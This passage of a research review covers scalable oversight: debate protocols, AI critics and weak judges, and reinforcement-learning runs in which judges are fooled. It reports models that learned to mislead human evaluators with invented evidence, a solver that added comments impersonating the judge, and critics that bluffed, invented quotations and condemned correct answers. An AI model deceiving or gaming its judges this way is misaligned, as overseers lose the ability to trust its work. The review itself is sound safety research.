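Each round compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses if she predicted the opposite. The stakes grow each round, and at the end a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

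In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the ten intervals has a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice does not know where it is either. Whichever interval she picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that interval into ten again, he is off by only one. Since she cannot identify a large error in his probabilities, she gains almost nothing from the false claim, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

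The same tactic could defeat an honest Alice. If she presents ten true steps that must all hold, a dishonest Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false and claim that the whole argument fails. Again, no single estimate is far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ·ε.

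In the earlier example, two-thirds of the papers support a claim, and the majority reverses only if at least a quarter of those supporting papers are wrong. A 25% chance of error in each can be enough to make the majority certain to reverse, so ρ is 1 / 0.25, or 4. For ten steps that must all hold, a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make it certain that at least one fails, so ρ is 10.

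An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. If she is dishonest, Bob can hold her average reward close to zero. He needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that can be split into a few parts at a time.

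The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim in her own argument and that the human is right at the end. The protocol rejects a true answer if every argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because they think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. But a long mathematical proof is unstable in this sense even when it is sound. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

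The rule against fragile arguments described earlier, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, works for the same class of questions but gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed sub-claim. If every step in an argument must hold, ρ equals the number of sub-claims in each split and ρ^d is the size of the whole argument, so finding the flaw takes about as much work as checking everything, as Barnes and Christiano feared.

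### Judges who check and judges who summarise

A critique can also fail because the evaluator doesn't check its claim, even when the claim is short and easy to check. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. A strong model wrote an answer and a weaker model judged it. In the debates, a copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. In the comparison, the strong model defended its own answer unopposed. Unlike in ordinary consultancy, no model had to argue for an assigned position.

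The critic helped three of the five model pairs. The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts in which its verdict was correct.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
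|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes for the last two pairs are not statistically significant. In the three successful pairs, judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Opus 4.5 also rejected too many correct answers when it judged answers alone. The critic's opening message raised its approval of correct answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5.

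*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure in detail. In the success, the problem asked for a tree (a branching network) with n points whose branch sizes add up to a given number s. The program rejected s only if it was below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, for which the minimum is 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

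In the failed case, a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic correctly said so. In its table of checks, the gpt-oss judge cited a special case for n = 0 that was not in the code. It rejected the objection with high confidence, although tracing a few lines by hand would have confirmed the error. A checkable critique is therefore not enough if the evaluator only appears to check it.

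In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both conditions failed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. Most of the critics' mistakes were approving wrong answers, and a judge that relies on the critic would tend to repeat them.

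The benefit also depended on the judge. With a stronger judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the original judge and a simpler prompt, it was 7.3, and with both changes it was 1.9 and no longer significant. The gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic, while its performance with one hardly changed. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the author's defence and construct its own tests. The judge sometimes invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected programs that both debaters considered correct. Telling an evaluator to check more can therefore make it less accurate if it makes mistakes in its checks.

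Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the successful judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer labelling answers of this kind could save money by asking for a single critique instead of a debate. This may not hold for tasks where the author has a good reply to a false objection, or where only several rounds would narrow the dispute to something the judge can check.

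### When style decides

Liu and colleagues tested how much an argument's style matters when judges cannot check the facts. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the stories, so they knew only what the models told them.

The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The new version was longer, used more jargon, contained logical fallacies, or relied on people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive. They rewrote the speeches against the culprit in some debates and those against the innocent suspect in others, to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate from a set of 64 manipulated debates and four originals.

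The manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose the side that used manipulation. Each of the four techniques had an estimated effect of between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

Liu and colleagues tested each of these debates on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away. They rewrote the others until they passed. Without this screening, the average effect of the manipulative techniques would probably be smaller. However, a debater that learns from its wins would also keep the techniques that work, so the effect measured with screening may be more relevant to training.

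Only 30% of the judges who saw a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the manipulation. Those who could chose the manipulative side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who couldn't. Warning judges about such techniques might therefore help, but this comparison doesn't show that it would, because the people who noticed the manipulation may have been better judges anyway. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but they too may have been better judges anyway.

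Judges were also more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63% versus 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Judges were right only about half the time overall, so these debates gave them little help in finding the culprit.

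### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An adviser can make an evaluator less dependent on trust by giving evidence without its own conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this with the AI fact-checker described in the first section. They gave raters the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was less accurate on these than unaided raters were, so raters had good reason not to follow it blindly.

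The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But on the sentences it judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and also showing raters the AI's stated confidence did not stop them from over-relying on it.

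Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better.

| Sentences | Unaided raters | Raters with evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The improvement in the second row is too small to be statistically reliable, but there was no sign of harm. Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy over the whole set, to 73.3%. The quotations could help even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

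Another group of raters saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This one-round debate removed both the over-reliance and the benefit, and these raters did about as well as those without help. They may have ignored both sides. The result suggests that a critic should quote the source that contradicts an answer and let the evaluator draw the conclusion, though this works only if the evaluator can understand the source.

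Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 91.3% when several raters with evidence voted on each uncertain sentence and the AI's verdict was used for the rest. It was 89.3% when the raters were unaided, and 87.7% for the AI alone. Practice may explain part of the difference between the two groups of raters, because the researchers drew both from the same pool and tested the group with evidence later.

In a still later round, unaided raters' average accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped raters on the uncertain sentences (p = 0.65), and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters (p = 0.004). A developer who introduces an AI assistant because it helps new raters would therefore need to keep testing whether it helps them as they gain experience.

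### Critiques of critiques

If an evaluator cannot check a critique, another critic could check it first. Shao and colleagues used a second model this way when they trained DeepSeek's proof checker. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating the step. It suggests that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still, and so on.

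They tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered directly. Others saw two of these answers with their reasoning, compared them and gave their own answer. People at the next level also saw two such comparisons, and so on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher |
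|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | not tested |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | not tested |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | not tested |

People's confidence also rose or held steady with each level, and they usually needed less time. For Chinese reading, the time dropped from 17.8 minutes per question to 10.3.

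However, people at higher levels also had more of other people's work to draw on. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each critique of critiques with a majority vote among first-level critiques that took a similar total effort. The advantage shrank to between zero and four points, or fewer than three of the 64 questions. The results are encouraging, but much of the improvement may come from pooling several attempts rather than from critiques being easier to judge.

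Gains were less consistent when people judged answers and critiques written by AI. Wen and colleagues tested this with two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the participants did.

| Questions and model | Person's own answer | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
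| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Reading the model's answers helped people a lot, and reading its critiques helped a little more in three of the four tests. At the last level, accuracy fell in three of the four tests. These changes amount to only a few questions each, so they do not show where the benefit ends, but they give no sign that it continues indefinitely. The researchers had also removed every question that a model always got wrong, and these consistent errors are the ones that most resemble confident errors.

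When models did all the judging, extra levels of critique brought little improvement. The reason seems to be that once two critics had accepted the same false claim, another level almost never overturned it. When the judging model read one text with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B chose correctly 42% to 56% of the time, depending on the level. When both texts were wrong, Gemma recovered the right answer in 13.6% of cases at the first level, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third, while Qwen did so in at most 1.6% of cases at any level.

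## Training with a critic and a fallible judge

Most of the critics described so far reviewed answers that did not change in response to the critiques. In training, the judge's verdicts become rewards, and the answering model learns to earn more of them. A critic may expose most wrong answers at first and far fewer later, because training rewards the wrong answers it fails to expose.

Training can reinforce even a rare mistake by the judge. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem and the judge passes one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the formula in the first section gives the passed answer an advantage of about 2.6. The advantage was only 1 in that section's example, where the judge passed two answers out of four. If the judge had rejected all eight answers, the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from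 the problem.

Developers can train the critic as well, so that it keeps up with the answering model. But this critic is rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer is wrong, even when the answer is right, so it will probably learn to object to every answer. In the first section's illustrative example, raising the rate of false objections (f) from 0.1 to 1 would turn the net gain of 0.8 points into a loss of 23.5.

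### Models that learned to mislead people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is the best-known evidence that training can make a model more misleading. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the outputs from before and after training. In the first task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per judgment. In the second, it wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

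The rewards came from substitutes for human judgment. For the reading task, a second model set the reward by predicting either evaluators' verdicts on similar arguments or chatbot users' preferences. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

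| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' true accuracy. On the reading task, it also led evaluators to approve more wrong answers with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase in wrong approvals was mainly at 75% confidence. These ratings are not exact probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from answering "50%".

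After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the result.

However, the training set-up made it unusually hard to succeed honestly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reading model usually received only the beginning of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible.

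When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both models the full text, used a newer base model and let it reason first, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only the version with predicted preferences, not the human study. The original researchers defend the limits as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, because people with little time can't check long documents either. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about judges who cannot check an answer than about ordinary training on human ratings.

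Training debaters gave more hopeful results on the same reading questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that a judge became more accurate when they trained models to win debates. But they assigned each debater a side, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

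### Mathematics with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested that directly. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the model could at first, but the model soon surpassed it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one reference run that rewarded correct answers directly.

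In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The debate version used the short form described in the first section, with the same model as both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The game is *constant-sum*, meaning that the two rewards always add up to the same amount (here 1, before penalties for length or format), so each player can gain only at the other's expense.

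To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge passes, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it passes and FN the right ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can be misleading, because a judge that passes every solution is 70% accurate when 70% of them are right. In the invented cases below, the MCC falls by about the same amount whether the solver or the critic has fooled the judge.

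| Judge | Right solutions passed, of 70 | Wrong solutions passed, of 30 | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 63 | 6 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the solver | 68 | 24 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 | 1 | 49% | 0.28 |

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The reference run, with true answers as the reward, peaked at 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered

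(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth.

That percentage is imprecise and represents a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline three times, the debate version four times and the reference once. If the reference run's true peak were 75.9%, the low end of its statistical interval, the critic would have recovered about 66% of the gap. They calculate a 99.9% probability that the debate version had the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

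The lasting accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop training there.

The baseline solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, which may explain why the judge failed. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

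Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver then fooled it sooner. A critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further, making the solver nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic and the normal judge. The normal judge did not benefit from rebuttals, which is consistent with the finding that a critic's first message provided most of the benefit in debates without training.

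Two simpler changes without a critic, showing the judge a pair of solutions to compare and making the solver write numbered steps, both did worse than the baseline. With the critic, however, the solver took longer to reach its peak, because half of each training batch went to the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

### Critics that learned to fool the judge

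The benefit depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work.

Even with a limit, the critic raised real objections to skipped steps but also complained about ambiguous wording, used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, as expected given its reward. Against the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

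A word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error fully, and it addresses only one weakness of one judge. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found that two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o had almost no preference. Style generally biased the models more than length did, mostly in favor of formatted text over plain prose, and a word limit doesn't stop a critic from using formatting such as bold type.

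Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie because they use it only in training, to push the solver toward answers that survive attack. They then discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. This reasoning does not apply to a critic that reviews existing labels, because each time the evaluator believes a false objection, a correct label becomes wrong.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to train a critic to be honest by using the true answers in its reward. The critic learned to classify fixed solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but progress was slow when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too noisy to learn from. In this experiment, persuading the judge seems to have been harder than recognising the error, although evidence in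 the first section suggested that accepting a sound critique might be the easy step.

### A second experiment with a different result

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring outcome. They trained Qwen3-30B models on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose, ending between the accuracy of a model trained without a critic and one trained on true answers. But in longer debates, where the critic spoke twice, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers.

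The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often agreed with the solver in its first message and then attacked the solution in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, this happened more slowly and to a lesser extent. Wells and colleagues blame the design of the game, which gave the critic no incentive to be honest and always let it have the last word.

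The solver can improve despite inaccurate verdicts because training compares its answers with one another. Suppose that, after the critique, the judge passes 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, only 43% of the verdicts are correct. But a right answer gets six times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours right answers even though the verdicts would be too inaccurate to use as labels in a test set.

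Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the difficulty of the task. They argue that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so both solver and critic still had real skills to learn. They also updated all of the model's parameters.

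Their explanation is plausible, but neither team varied these factors one at a time, and Wells and colleagues report results from a single random seed. The word limit is another possible reason, because without it Kenton and colleagues' critic came to dominate the judge, as Wells and colleagues' critic did.

Wells and colleagues propose penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for checks that could prove them wrong, such as a specific counterexample, and allowing them to agree. Neither team has shown that these rules remain effective under training. A rule with good theoretical guarantees may also be hard for models to learn. Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*, and the players settled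 into unhelpful strategies, though the models were very small, with one billion parameters.

### Whether the critic needs training

If training teaches critics to bluff, a developer might prefer to leave the critic untrained. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this option in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* by selecting among samples instead of updating a model. They generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every solution-critique pair. Choosing the solutions with the highest scores imitates training the solver, and choosing the critiques that lower those scores most imitates training the critic.

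On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique that was not chosen for its strength reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the strongest critiques brought no detectable further gain on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and consider it essential to train the critic together with the solver. In their preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than the baseline. Gould and colleagues used only 28 questions in their main analysis, and their method cannot reproduce tricks that a model learns on one problem and applies to others. They suggest that a trained critic may start to help only once the solver has learned to exploit a fixed one. That would fit the argument at the start of this section, since a fixed critic's blind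 spots stay the same while the solver learns to exploit them.

### Mistakes that spread to new questions

A judge's mistakes do the most damage when a model can apply what it learns from them to other questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which small models were taught to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". When a lenient judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the model memorised it, with almost no effect on its answers to other questions.

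A judge's doubts about a whole category did spread to the model. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. In another test, the researchers changed only the 12 verdicts by hand, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges shared the doubt.

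These runs had no critic, but a critic could cause similar damage by persuading a judge to reject one kind of correct answer. In a related result from mathematics, Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards for true answers did. They infer that a trick that fools a judge works on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

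### From mathematics to people and open-ended tasks

These researchers could see when the judge was failing because answers to math problems can be checked. On a task without checkable answers, such as open-ended research, a developer could still notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but might not notice one that wins slightly too often with plausible false objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on such tasks by using a stronger model's verdicts in place of true answers. But that model may share some of the judge's mistakes, as the section on shared errors showed.

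Persuasive but false arguments may also be harder to reject in subjects where no calculation can settle the dispute. But mathematics may have made the critic's task harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Finding the fault was therefore not always enough, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. If the judge had instead been asked whether the argument was sound, as with the proof about 12, one clear fault would have been enough.

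Unlike a human evaluator, the judge in these experiments was a model related to the solver, with similar training, and it could not learn from having been fooled. A person might grow suspicious of a critic that calls every solution catastrophic, but could also get tired or trust a critic that sounds like an expert. The people who judged the detective-story debates described earlier could be manipulated too. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use one generation of models to judge the next, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. If they are right, their experiment resembles future practice more closely than a study with human judges would.

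None of these training experiments with critics measured confident errors separately. Kenton and colleagues' eight votes could easily be used to do so, because a unanimous vote for a wrong solution is an error the judge makes consistently. The MCC combines unanimous errors with split-vote errors, so it could stay stable if a critic corrected close decisions while the number of unanimous errors grew.
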